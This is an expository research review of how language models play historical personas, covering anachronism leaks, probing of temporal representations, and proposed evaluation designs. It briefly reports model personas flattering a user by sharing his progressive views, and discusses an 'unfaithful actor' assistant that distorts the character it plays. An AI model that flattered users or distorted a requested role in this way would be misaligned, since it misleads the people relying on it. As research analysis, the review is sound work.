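Researchers disagree about whether a faithful persona requires a model that lacks later knowledge or one that has enough knowledge of both periods to distinguish them. Göttlich and colleagues favour the first, since a model cannot reveal what it never learned. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens leaned towards the same view in 2025, after prompting had failed to produce convincing period prose.

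By September 2026, those three and their colleagues on *Chronologic* had become more optimistic about modern models. *Chronologic* suggests that the first plausible historical chatbots may come from "higher levels of self-conscious reflection" rather than from withholding modern knowledge. It cites the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who held that we understand the past by combining its outlook with our own, not by forgetting what we know. It also argues that a period-only model has to take on some modern influence before it can talk to people today, and Talkie's tuning supports this.

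The evidence for using models trained only on old text is strongest where a researcher needs probabilities or forecasts. Talkie assigns genuine period answers a higher probability than its web-trained twin does. In Li and colleagues' forecasting test, telling modern models to ignore later events removed only about half of their advantage. Underwood and colleagues describe an experiment in which a researcher would take a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book and measure how the probability a model assigns to it changes with the date, country or type of book. They say that no model they tested is yet accurate enough for this.

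For writing and conversation, the evidence favours knowledgeable models. The best of them scored more than twice as high as Talkie on *Chronologic*'s writing questions, and reasoning models can usually choose a genuine passage over their own weak imitation. Underwood and colleagues think better reasoning may explain much of the recent progress, since companies are unlikely to have trained their models specifically for this task.

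Besides knowing about later events, the leading commercial models have, among other differences, had much more training than Talkie in following instructions, which Talkie struggles to do. Talkie's web twin, the matching model trained on web text, would be a closer comparison, but *Chronologic*'s published writing scores do not include it. A fairer test would tune both models on the same old manuals, give them the same personas and dates, and have readers compare their replies with genuine texts. If the web twin wrote better but also predicted events after the persona's date more accurately, that would suggest that training on web text improves the writing but lets later knowledge affect the persona's answers.

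## What the failures show about how models represent time

A model playing Darwin on 1 June 1858 may describe the Linnean Society meeting of 1 July because it does not represent the meeting as later than 1 June, or because it represents the order of events correctly but fails to use it. The reply looks the same in both cases, so researchers have also examined the internals of models whose parameters are public.

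### Reading a date from a name

When a model processes a name such as "Charles Darwin", each of its layers produces several thousand numbers, called *activations*. A *linear probe* is a simple formula that predicts something from these numbers, such as the year the person died:

estimated year = *b* + *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

Here *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the activations. Researchers fit the constant *b* and the weights *w* using people whose death years they know, then test the formula on other people.

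Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, did this for 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000. They measured success as the share of the variation in death years that the probe accounts for:

R² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

where *y* is the true year, *ŷ* the estimate and *ȳ* the average of the true years. R² is 1 if every estimate is right and 0 if the probe does no better than always giving the average. For Llama-2 70B it was 0.84 for death years, 0.89 for the release dates of songs, films and books since 1950, and 0.75 for newspaper headlines from 2010 to 2020. More complicated formulas did hardly any better.

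A good probe score shows that a researcher can extract the date from the activations, but the model may never do so. The probe learned from thousands of labelled examples and could be combining clues that the model leaves separate. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore also intervened on a smaller model, Llama-2 7B, as it completed sentences saying that a work "was written in 19". Setting a single neuron's activity to different levels changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. This is better evidence that the model uses the date signal, at least for this kind of sentence.

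In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) showed that a high R² can be reached without a language model's activations. He replaced them with *static word vectors*, fixed lists of numbers that record which words tend to appear near each other. Averaging the vectors for the words in a name, with no further processing, predicted death years with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. Vectors for whole Wikipedia entries reached 0.80, about the same as Llama-2 7B on the same people.

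He also found that Llama-2 7B's probe, with an R² of 0.78, had a median error of 95 years. The death years span almost 2,800 years, so a probe can have a high R² if it gets the century roughly right. Within a century, the correlation between estimated and true years was only 0.12, so the probe could hardly be used to determine whether the botanist Robert Brown died before or after Darwin.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers a reason for this kind of rough timeline. Words for nearby times occur together more often than words for distant ones, and training on that pattern alone arranges their representations along a smooth curve. *The Other Mind* (2025) suggests that the scale is also uneven. In ten open models, neurons that respond to years tracked, to varying degrees, the logarithm of a year's distance from 2025. On such a scale, 2023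 and 2024 are more than a hundred times as far apart as 1858 and 1859. The neurons responded to bare year numbers, and events may not follow the same scale. If they do, a persona from 1858 needs finer distinctions than the scale easily provides.

### How a year changes the answer

A persona prompt supplies a date as well as a name, so it matters how a model uses the date to choose an answer. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, studied this in three small chat models with prompts such as "In 2004, the president of South Korea was". In each model, they found one or two *attention heads* that mattered for dated facts but not for undated ones. Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier words to later ones.

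Switching these heads off lowered the average probability of the correct dated answer from 29.7 to 25.6 per cent in Llama-2 7B and from 35.4 to 26.0 per cent in Phi-3-mini. Scores on undated facts moved by less than one point. Wrong answers became more likely around the years when South Korea changed presidents. The heads also responded, more weakly, when the prompt described 2004 as the year of the Athens Olympics instead of giving the number, so they react to more than digits. But the models kept most of their ability to recall dated facts with the heads switched off.

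Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied how a year in the prompt affects the answer in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For example, the answer to "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" is Real Madrid in 2010 and Juventus in 2020. When they copied the activations at the end of a name from a prompt with one year into a prompt with another, the output shifted towards the answer for the first year, so the year had changed the model's representation of the person. The year also influenced the answer separately, because the model uses it directly when processing the last word of the prompt.

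A general signal for a year, estimated from other people, reproduced at most about a quarter of this effect. These models therefore seem to have no single representation of the current date that a prompt could set to 1858. The date in the prompt has to change how the model treats Wallace, the Linnean Society and the unfinished book separately, so it could work for one and fail for another.

Niwa and colleagues kept only questions that the models answered correctly, so their results explain how models place facts in time when they succeed. Choosing the team for a given year is also a more clearly defined task than leaving out everything that came later. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) reports internal features that respond to contemporary public figures or to talk of the coronavirus pandemic, and proposes that people and events serve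 as markers of time. If so, a famous name in a question could suggest a period that conflicts with the date in the prompt.

### Stating one year and implying another

A model can also give the right date but write as if it were another year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) compares the year a model states with the year its verb tenses imply. If the most likely continuation of "In 2015 there" is "was", the model is treating 2015 as past. The implied present is the first year for which "is", "are" and "will" together are more likely than "was" and "were".

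Researchers trained a model with 1 billion parameters on prompts that stated the current year, then tested it with every year from 1900 to 2250. It named the right year 94.6 per cent of the time, but its grammar matched the stated year only 1.7 per cent of the time. The present implied by its grammar always fell between 2019 and 2030. Size helped in some cases. Qwen3.5 27B always named the right year, and its grammar matched for 53.3 per cent of years, but no other model they tested reached 40 per cent on the grammar measure.

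Directly editing the model's parameters could shift either the year a persona stated or the year its replies implied, but shifting one left the other almost unchanged. Asking a persona what year it is therefore reveals little about the rest of its replies. The digital Roosevelt's "in my day" might reflect a similar mismatch between stated and implied year, although nobody has examined that system's activations.

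In *Time Travel Engine*, An, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to shift everything about a model's writing to an earlier era at once. They calculated how activations differ between modern text and text from earlier eras, then added the difference while the model was writing. A question about how to live well then produced Shakespearean spelling and advice about virtue. But even with the best method for each of four models, 19 to 30 per cent of the people and things mentioned came from after the target era. The eras were also very broad, with "modern" English starting in 1700, so Darwin was in the same era as people living today. For the oldest era, removing the part of the added difference associated with style led to more of these later references, which suggests that the models partly identify a period by how people wrote.

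### Asking the dead about presidents

*Concept Incongruence* (Bai, Peng and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct study of time in role-play. The researchers had four models play 100 real people who died between 1890 and 1993, including Marie Curie, Albert Einstein and Marilyn Monroe. They asked each persona to name American presidents, either by number ("Who was the 46th U.S. president?") or by year, from 30 years before the person's death to 30 years after. Outside role-play, the models answered all these questions correctly.

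Bai and colleagues expected the personas to answer questions about the time before their deaths and abstain on later ones. On questions about the period after the persona's death, Llama 3.1 8B abstained 18.7 per cent of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.6 per cent, and Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4.1 nano less than 3 per cent.

Some replies abstained and then answered anyway, so the researchers counted abstentions and answers separately. Llama still gave an answer to 93.8 per cent of the questions about the time after death, and about 60 per cent of its abstentions came with one. Its Marie Curie said that she didn't know who the 46th president was, asked her husband, and reported that it was Joe Biden. (Pierre Curie died in 1906.)

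Abstention rose gradually around the year of death instead of jumping at it. Bai and colleagues concluded that the models have no clear boundary there, but an average over many personas can rise gradually even if a model has a sharp boundary for each one. Suppose a model always abstained after a fixed year for each persona, but put that year anywhere from ten years too early to ten years too late. Each persona's abstention rate would jump from 0 to 100 per cent, while the average would climb steadily over twenty years. Separate curves for each persona would show whether the individual boundaries are sharp.

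The prompt is a bigger problem for their conclusion. It instructed the model to play the role and "only output the answer to the questions", then named the person. It gave no date and did not rule out later knowledge. The models had no way to tell which of the rules set out earlier for questions about the future applied, and the request for only an answer discouraged abstaining. Bai and colleagues say that the right behaviour is an open question, since some users may want a persona who can discuss the present.

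### What the probes found during role-play

Role-play also made the models less accurate. When Llama did not abstain, it was right 92 per cent of the time. Gemma and GPT-4.1 nano each lost about 8 points, while Claude lost very little. Accuracy also fell when the models played six living celebrities, including Taylor Swift, so the personas' deaths were not the cause.

To look for a cause, Bai and colleagues trained a probe to tell from Llama's activations whether a person was dead or alive. The probe was right almost every time after "Tell me something about" and the person's name, but only about 85 per cent of the time after "You are" and the name. They interpret this as a weaker representation of death during role-play. But a speaker is normally alive, so a model playing Monroe faithfully ought to represent her as alive in some respects. The same objection applies to their results from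 asking Llama directly. Its answers about who was dead were right 100 per cent of the time outside role-play and 88.9 per cent within it, but an in-character Monroe would say that she was alive.

Each year-of-death probe had to distinguish prompts set a given number of years before a person's death from prompts set the same number of years after it. The probes did worse the closer the year was to the death, both in and out of role-play. Each probe had only 466 examples, but the number was the same at every distance, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the pattern.

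The exact year of death may still be available to the model in another form. When asked directly, Llama gave the right year about 91 per cent of the time outside role-play and 84 per cent within it. A prompt that only mentions a person and a year does not require the model to compare that year with the year of death, and a probe cannot detect the result of a comparison the model has not made.

A third set of probes estimated dates from questions about presidents' terms and the release of songs, films and books. In the table, the rank correlation measures how well the estimates preserve the order of events. The error is the root mean square error, which measures the typical size of a mistake but gives extra weight to large ones.

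| | Llama, no role | Llama, in role | Gemma, no role | Gemma, in role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidents, rank correlation | 0.996 | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| Presidents, error in years | 2.6 | 10.8 | 2.2 | 5.4 |
| Artworks, rank correlation | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Artworks, error in years | 7.3 | 7.7 | 8.2 | 8.9 |
| Artworks, correct yes-or-no answers | 85.0% | 38.6% | 93.0% | 81.8% |

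Because the order of presidents stayed the same while the error grew, Bai and colleagues suggest that role-play shifts the model's whole timeline. But they trained the role-play probes on role-play activations, so a shift that was the same for every persona should have mostly disappeared. A shift that varies by persona would fit better, since they tested the probes on personas that were not in the training data.

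The artwork results cast doubt on their view that the shift also explains the loss of accuracy. Llama's accuracy on whether a work came out in a given year fell by 46 points, while the probe's error grew by less than half a year. An accuracy of 38.6 per cent is worse than tossing a coin, which suggests a systematic cause. The works date from 1950 to 2020, so many appeared after the persona's death. A model playing Marie Curie that says "no" when asked whether a film came out in 1994 may be staying in character, but the test counts that answer as wrong if the film did come out that year.

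Even when the model is not playing a role, the artwork probes recover only a coarse timeline. The rank correlation for Llama was 0.87 over seven decades, but it ranged from −0.11 to 0.31 within five-year periods, as expected when the estimates have a typical error of more than seven years.

### A stricter prompt

Bai and colleagues then wrote a prompt that gave the persona's year of death, limited the persona to what was known by then, and told the model to "check the year of your death and year of the events". The rate of abstention on questions about events after the persona's death rose to about 94 per cent for Llama and 98 per cent for Claude, and by 66 percentage points for Gemma and 87 for GPT-4.1 nano. The change in abstention at the year of death became much sharper, and the share of abstentions that also included an answer fell from 60 to 4.7 per cent.

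Most of the original failures therefore came from the lack of something that a few sentences could supply. But the prompt added the date, the rule and the reminder to compare all at once, so it is unclear which of them the models needed. A tester could separate these by giving some personas only the year of death, some only the rule, and some both.

The stricter prompt also made the answers the models did give less accurate, by a further 6.5 points for Llama and 8.1 for Gemma, and raised the probe's error on artworks to 8.2 and 9.3 years. Bai and colleagues suggest that deeper immersion in the role distorts the timeline further. The longer instructions might also simply have distracted small models.

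### Three explanations

A model may leak facts from after the persona's date because it represents no precise cutoff, because it represents one but doesn't apply it, or because the instruction is ambiguous. These explanations predict different patterns of leaks for events soon after that date and long after it.

| Explanation | Soon after the date | Long after the date | With a strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
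| No precise boundary | Many leaks, and some denials of events just before the date | Few leaks | Little change for close events unless the prompt supplies their dates |
| Boundary not applied | Leaks, even if the model orders the dates correctly when asked | Leaks here too | Fewer leaks, especially if the model checks dates before replying |
| Ambiguous instruction | Leaks | About as many leaks | Hardly any leaks at any distance |

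Some models' errors fit well with the idea that they represent the cutoff as an imprecise boundary. In the tests by Ding and colleagues, GPT-5.4 leaked far less about events a month from the cutoff than about events a day from it. Gemini 3.1 Pro does not fit this pattern, because its leak rate barely changed with distance. Llama 3.3 70B does not fit it either, because in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* it still confirmed many events from nine years after the cutoff.

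Ambiguity probably explains most of the failures Bai and colleagues saw with their basic prompt, since a stricter prompt removed most of the answers given after the character's death. But ambiguity cannot explain failures under explicit rules. Under one prompt in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, the model is "strictly forbidden" from reasoning about later information, yet models still often relied on events that the question never mentioned. The forecasting models tested by Li and colleagues also kept about half of their advantage despite an explicit cutoff.

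These cases are consistent with a model having a boundary but failing to apply it. So are the results in *CHARM*, where some models recognised a limit when asked and then ignored it. Zhang's scenes give the clearest support, because some models used the secret even though leaving it out required no knowledge of dates. Underwood and colleagues found that reasoning models can usually detect the weakness of their own period writing, so these models have some relevant knowledge that they don't use while writing.

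The explanations can all be true of the same model. When a persona has a date and a clear rule, an imprecise representation of time seems most likely to matter for events within days or weeks of that date. Leaks about distant events and hindsight seem better explained by the model failing to apply the boundary. The evidence from inside models is weaker than the evidence from replies, because it comes only from open models, most of them small. The strongest commercial models leak much less in Zhang's scenes, and they may represent time more precisely.

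A Darwin persona could help separate the explanations. The tester would ask about events from June and July 1858, from 1859 and from the 1870s, under a plain prompt, a strict rule, and a strict rule with the date of each event supplied. Each period needs several equally well-known events, because the *Origin* is so famous that it might leak for that reason alone. If the strict rule stops the leaks about the 1870s but only the supplied dates stop those about June and July, the model had a boundary but an imprecise one. If the persona still describes the Linnean Society meeting when the prompt gives both the persona's date and the meeting's, the model had the dates it needed but did not apply them.

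## What the failures show about whom the model is playing

Suppose a visitor greets the simulated Darwin of 1 June 1858, and Darwin strokes his long white beard and says that everyone's view of the Creation deserves equal respect. Darwin grew the beard in the 1860s, and it appears in the famous photographs of him as an old man. The remark about respect sounds more like a chatbot being agreeable. A model with a good sense of dates could still make both mistakes, so it helps to ask whom the model is playing.

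A model asked to play Darwin may be doing at least three different things. It may remain a general assistant that borrows Darwin's manners and facts but keeps its own values and readiness to answer. It may produce a composite of the material by and about Darwin, from his letters to school textbooks and cartoons. Or it may represent Darwin at a particular moment, with the knowledge and plans he had then.

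| Account | Anachronisms to expect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant in costume | Modern attitudes and explanations, much the same for every persona | Equal respect for everyone's view |
| Composite | Things from other parts of the person's life, and legends about them | The white beard |
| Person at a moment | Few, mostly about events close to the persona's date | Mentioning Robert Brown's death nine days early |

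The accounts can overlap. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a hypothesis that developers' later training shapes the assistant from fragments of many speakers in the original training text. If so, the assistant playing the character is also a composite.

### Many possible Darwins

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) offers a way to describe chatbots without treating them as people. It discusses *base models*, which have been trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants. A prompt works like the opening of a script, and the model continues it with what the character in the script would plausibly say.

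They then qualify the comparison with acting, since a model never commits to a single character, unlike an actor who studies one part in advance. They call the model, together with the procedure that picks its words, a *simulator*, and the characters it produces *simulacra*. At any point, many characters fit the conversation so far, and the simulator maintains a "superposition" of them, a probability distribution that narrows as the conversation goes on.

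They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that agrees to think of an object doesn't choose one. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and when the player gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object.

The prompt "You are Charles Darwin, and it is 1 June 1858" could introduce the naturalist himself, a museum actor, a character in a novel or a pupil's first-person homework. If an early reply mentions the *Origin*, which was published in 1859, the conversation no longer fits the real Darwin of 1858, and the model may carry on as one of the others. This could be one reason why a single mistake leads to more.

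A tester can look for such a mixture by regenerating a reply many times. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that widely varying answers are a sign that the model is making them up, while a stable false answer points to wrong information in its parameters. If Darwin calls his book *Natural Selection* in half the replies and *On the Origin of Species* in the other half, the model seems to be playing two versions of Darwin rather than one with a poor memory.

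Shanahan and colleagues give an example that comes close to playing a person at a particular moment. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may state that France are the champions. They describe it as playing a helpful, knowledgeable person "from the standpoint of 2018". The model keeps to that standpoint only because its training text lacks the later result, as is also true of a model trained only on text from a given period. A modern model playing Darwin doesn't have this help, because its training text covers what happened after his time.

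In their view, there is also no assistant playing the character, because a base model has no authentic voice of its own. But they add that further training may make the simulator harder to distinguish from its characters, and almost every chatbot that people use has had such training.

### The assistant underneath

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the idea to trained chatbots. It proposes that a model first learns to simulate many characters, and that further training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. A model asked to play Darwin could therefore either switch from the Assistant to Darwin or play the Assistant playing Darwin.

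They also discuss the possibility of an "unfaithful actor", a character who distorts the part it is playing, as an actor would by making Hamlet call for higher pay for actors. On the costume account, the Assistant is an unfaithful actor, although its distortions need not serve any purpose.

One of their experiments found the Assistant's preferences in text that the model was supposed to write as the user. A user describes two tasks, says that a coin toss will decide between them, and breaks off before giving the result. Heads means a harmless probability problem, and tails means helping to poison a city's water. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's sentence, it gave "heads" a probability of 88 per cent and "tails" 1 per cent. The pattern held across many versions, including ones that swapped heads and tails. Before assistant training, the same model usually gave each side about 50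 per cent.

Other evidence suggests that the Assistant is not always present. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, the model continued the text as if the request were part of a computer file. But historical personas normally run inside the chat format, where the Assistant's influence should be strongest.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant in the activations of three open models. They prompted the models to play 275 roles and averaged the activations for each role. The main difference between roles was how closely they resembled the Assistant, with consultants and reviewers at one end and bards and ghosts towards the other. The models often took on roles near the Assistant's end while still describing themselves as AI. When the researchers pushed the activations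 slightly away from that end, the models became more likely to take on a role completely. Pushing further often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

Role-play is therefore partly a matter of degree, and pushing a model away from the Assistant might replace modern manners with the exaggerated period style that *Chronologic* found. Lu and colleagues used character types rather than people from specific periods, so it is unknown whether pushing a model playing Darwin further from the Assistant would also make it leak fewer facts from after his time. Some of this structure forms before assistant training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found directions for character traits in one model after 0.22 per cent of its initial training, and most of them could still be used to steer its behaviour after assistant training.

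### What remains when the persona is gone

The best measured evidence for the costume account comes from *ANIMASK*. Zhang and colleagues had six models act out the rest of 40 unfinished stories. Whenever a character faced a choice with consequences, the researchers also ran the model without the persona, keeping only the character's name, location and factual memories. A judge then rated how forceful each action was on a five-step scale, from giving way to crossing a line by force, threats or deception.

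On about three-quarters of the choices, what the model did without the persona was already acceptable for the persona. Adding the persona led the model to a different, acceptable level of force on only 7 to 18 per cent of choices, depending on the model. When the model's choice without the persona conflicted with the persona, it was more often too cautious than too forceful. Only seven of the 240 replayed stories ended with a character achieving a goal, whereas 39 of the 40 human-written stories resolved the central conflict.

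Authors are expected to resolve their stories, so the endings alone are weak evidence. The comparison of single choices is more convincing. The researchers also chose little-known stories that none of the six models could continue or identify, so a composite of earlier writing about these characters is very unlikely to explain the results.

The characters could describe themselves well and still act out of character. Isolde, who puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint, affirmed this in every interview and scored 100 out of 100 for traits and values. She then backed away from a forceful act, just as the model did without her persona. Across all characters, the correlation between the trait score and how often the persona changed the model's action was between −0.22 and 0.09.

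These were fictional characters, and the scale measured force rather than period attitudes. If the same caution appears in historical role-play, a model playing Napoleon will tend to wait for more information. No single such reply would contain an anachronism, so a tester would see the problem only by comparing many personas.

### The Miranda Hypothesis

Jacob Thomas, a data scientist who builds historical personas, argues in *The Miranda Hypothesis* (2026) that a model playing a famous person plays a composite that follows popular culture more than documents. The name refers to Lin-Manuel Miranda, who wrote the musical *Hamilton*.

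The hypothesis is that models train on far more modern writing about a famous person than writing by that person, and that training does not rank a letter from 1789 above a recent social media post. The resulting persona would then blend several periods and match the person at no moment in their life.

Thomas gives examples rather than measurements. A simulated Alexander Hamilton, asked why he works so hard, describes himself as an orphan and immigrant determined to leave a legacy, much as he does in the musical. Asked about slavery, he presents himself as its lifelong opponent and says he belonged to an antislavery society. He leaves out that the real Hamilton handled transactions in enslaved people for relatives and clients, which makes the historical record much harder to summarise.

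The Lincoln example can be checked better against documents. A persona supposedly speaking in 1847 defends a president's power to act without Congress in an emergency, and adds that history has vindicated those who preserved the Union. To Thomas, this sounds like Lincoln as president during the Civil War. The remark about the Union is not conclusive, because a congressman in 1847 might have been thinking of Andrew Jackson's stand against South Carolina in the 1830s. But the persona's view of presidential power is nearly the opposite of the one Lincoln gave his law partner, William Herndon, in February 1848, when he wrote that the Constitution's framers had meant to prevent any "one man" from taking the country into war.

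Thomas also argues that personality tests cannot catch this kind of error. One such test, InCharacter, reports that personas match people's view of the character's personality 80.7 per cent of the time. That figure covers 32 characters and is not a score for Hamilton. A Hamilton based on the musical could do well on the test, since the judges' idea of Hamilton may come from the musical too. The Isolde example shows a related gap between describing a character and acting like one. Thomas's reasoning is sound, but nobody has reported giving the test to a Hamilton known to be anachronistic.

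The explanation from training data is also untested. An earlier statement of the hypothesis, *The Halpern Memo* (Thomas, 2026), attributes about 62 per cent of the text on Hamilton to the musical and 8 per cent to Hamilton's own writings, but labels these figures illustrative and the real proportions unknown. Thomas also conjectures that human raters reward the Hamilton they recognise, so that assistant training strengthens the composite.

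Some of Thomas's evidence fits the costume account just as well. In the memo, simulated versions of Washington, Hamilton, Jefferson and Franklin all discussed modern economics easily and sympathized with Thomas's progressive views. Franklin is not a character in the musical. An agreeable assistant seems the simpler explanation for why four different men would share a modern outlook that pleases the user.

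Thomas has designed an experiment with the historian Rick Halpern but has not reported results. The model plays Lincoln in 1847, 1858, 1860 and 1862–65. For each date, it answers the same five questions three times, once with Lincoln's writings from the time, once with a modern biography and once with only the date. A historian scores the 60 answers without knowing which material the model had, giving 40 per cent of the weight to avoiding anachronism, 35 to agreement with the documents and 25 to plausibility. Thomas predicts that the model will produce the most anachronisms with only the date and the fewest with Lincoln's writings, and that its answers based on the biography will sound misleadingly coherent.

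If the model's answer agrees with Lincoln's writings, this might show only that the model can follow a document it has just read. To check, the researchers could give it his other writings from the period, leave out the ones that address the question, and see whether its answer still agrees with the omitted ones.

### How much a name adds

If a famous name leads a model to draw on the legend attached to it, removing the name should change the persona. Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, replaced characters' names with a placeholder and measured how well three models played them. On a Chinese test with 77 characters, a scoring model rated consistency with the character from 1 to 5.

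| Model | With the name | Without the name |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.251 | 3.229 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.907 | 2.913 |
| GPT-4o | 2.884 | 2.792 |

Peng and Chen conclude that names give models hidden help, but the differences are small and only GPT-4o's is statistically significant. The test probably understates the effect, because the prompts kept the names of other characters. A model could still recognize Harry Potter, for example, from a description that names Ron and Hermione as his friends.

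The test also didn't measure anachronism. *Memory-Driven Role-Playing* (2026) includes separate scores for whether replies stay the same without the character's name and whether they reveal later parts of the plot. A tester could combine the two by checking whether a model playing Darwin reveals less about 1859 when the prompt replaces his name and his friends' names.

### Stock figures in 197 events

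A model playing a typical person has no biography to draw on, but it can still draw on a stock figure. Lamia, Hossain and Khan (2025) studied this in *Who Holds the Pen?* with 197 events from January 2000 to February 2025. For each event, GPT-4o spoke as someone directly affected and as someone more distant. For a mine collapse in Afghanistan, for example, it spoke as a survivor and as a government official.

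They measured caricature as *CoMPosT* did, by how recognisable and how exaggerated the personas were. To measure recognisability, they trained a classifier to separate the personas' replies from GPT-4o's neutral descriptions of the same events. The classifier was right 92.3 per cent of the time for directly affected personas and 94.9 per cent for the others.

To measure exaggeration, the researchers turned each reply into a list of numbers and placed it on a scale between words typical of the event and words typical of the persona. Directly affected personas averaged 0.458 on this scale and other personas 0.384, a moderate difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the same pattern.

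They also estimated how far the two accounts of each event, *d* and *i*, contradicted each other:

contradiction = ½ [P(*d* contradicts *i*) + P(*i* contradicts *d*)]

The probabilities came from a language model trained to compare statements. The average was only 0.070, although some political and military events scored above 0.8. Lamia and colleagues report that the average is significantly greater than zero, but this means little because a probability cannot be negative. Directly affected personas used slightly more passive verbs, but the two groups did not differ significantly in toxic language.

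The study compares the model's replies only with other replies by the model. A real survivor would also talk about fear and lost friends, so a high exaggeration score could reflect either caricature or accuracy. Comparing the replies with survivors' actual testimony would settle this. All the events are also recent, so the results concern stock figures in general and not figures from a particular period.

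### Why a slip does not identify the speaker

If a model playing Darwin tells a visitor on 1 June 1858 that his book will come out next November, all the usual explanations fit. The model may be acting as an assistant and trying to answer the question. It may be playing a composite Darwin, who is above all the author of the *Origin*. Or, if the prompt gave no rule about the future, it may have made a reasonable guess about what the visitor wanted.

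A tester should start by ruling out a vague prompt, since that is the easiest of these explanations to test. When Bai and colleagues asked models playing dead celebrities to name presidents who took office after the celebrities died, a strict prompt removed most of the failures. Failures that a strict prompt removes are poor evidence about whom the model was playing.

A composite can't explain some of the leaks. In the scenes from *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, characters revealed secrets that the researcher had just invented, which no biography or musical could have supplied. An assistant's habit of using whatever is in the prompt would explain these leaks, as would the storytelling habit that Zhang thinks models pick up from fiction.

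Even a correct reply may not show whom the model is playing. A model playing Darwin might be courteous to a visitor, but the assistant would have been courteous too. Questions are useful when the person's documents, the popular story and the assistant's normal behavior would each lead to a different answer.

### Comparisons that could separate the accounts

| Comparison | Assistant in costume | Composite | Person at a moment |
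|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin in 1858 and in 1868 | The same modern attitudes at both dates | The same famous Darwin at both dates | Replies change where his letters do |
| Darwin and Syms Covington in 1858 | Both share the assistant's attitudes | Darwin brings in his later fame, and Covington resembles a stock emigrant | Each knows what had reached him |
| Darwin and the assistant without a persona | They agree even where Darwin's letters differ | Darwin follows the popular story | Darwin follows his letters |

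A tester could ask the model, playing Darwin in 1857 and then in 1868, how he expects people to receive his ideas. In 1857 he expected contempt, but by 1868 he was famous. The tester then removes any years and titles that reveal the date, and readers try to match each reply to its year. If they are right about half the time, the model is playing much the same Darwin at both dates. The tester should also ask the model the same question without a persona, to see whether that Darwin mostly answers as the assistant would.

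Thomas's account of the Schuyler Mansion, the family home of Hamilton's wife, suggests another test. Visitors arrived believing that the family had three daughters, because the musical focuses on three. The family actually had fifteen children, eight of whom survived to adulthood. A tester could ask a simulated Hamilton in 1790 how many living brothers and sisters his wife has. The correct answer is seven. If the model gives that number out of character but answers two as Hamilton, the popular story is probably shaping the persona. An answer of seven from Hamilton would not rule this out, since the number could have come from the assistant rather than the persona.

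Comparing a famous person with an obscure one works best on a subject that has nothing to do with fame. Suppose the question is whether a doctor should tell a dying patient the truth, and the assistant without a persona says yes in 95 of 100 replies. If Darwin and Covington each say yes in 80, but only 30 of 100 comparable writers of the 1850s do, Darwin's legend can't be the main cause of the extra yes replies, because Covington hardly has one. The assistant's own view is a more likely cause. If Darwin says yes in 80 and Covington in 35, the cause is more likely specific to Darwin, and the tester should check his letters before calling the result an error.
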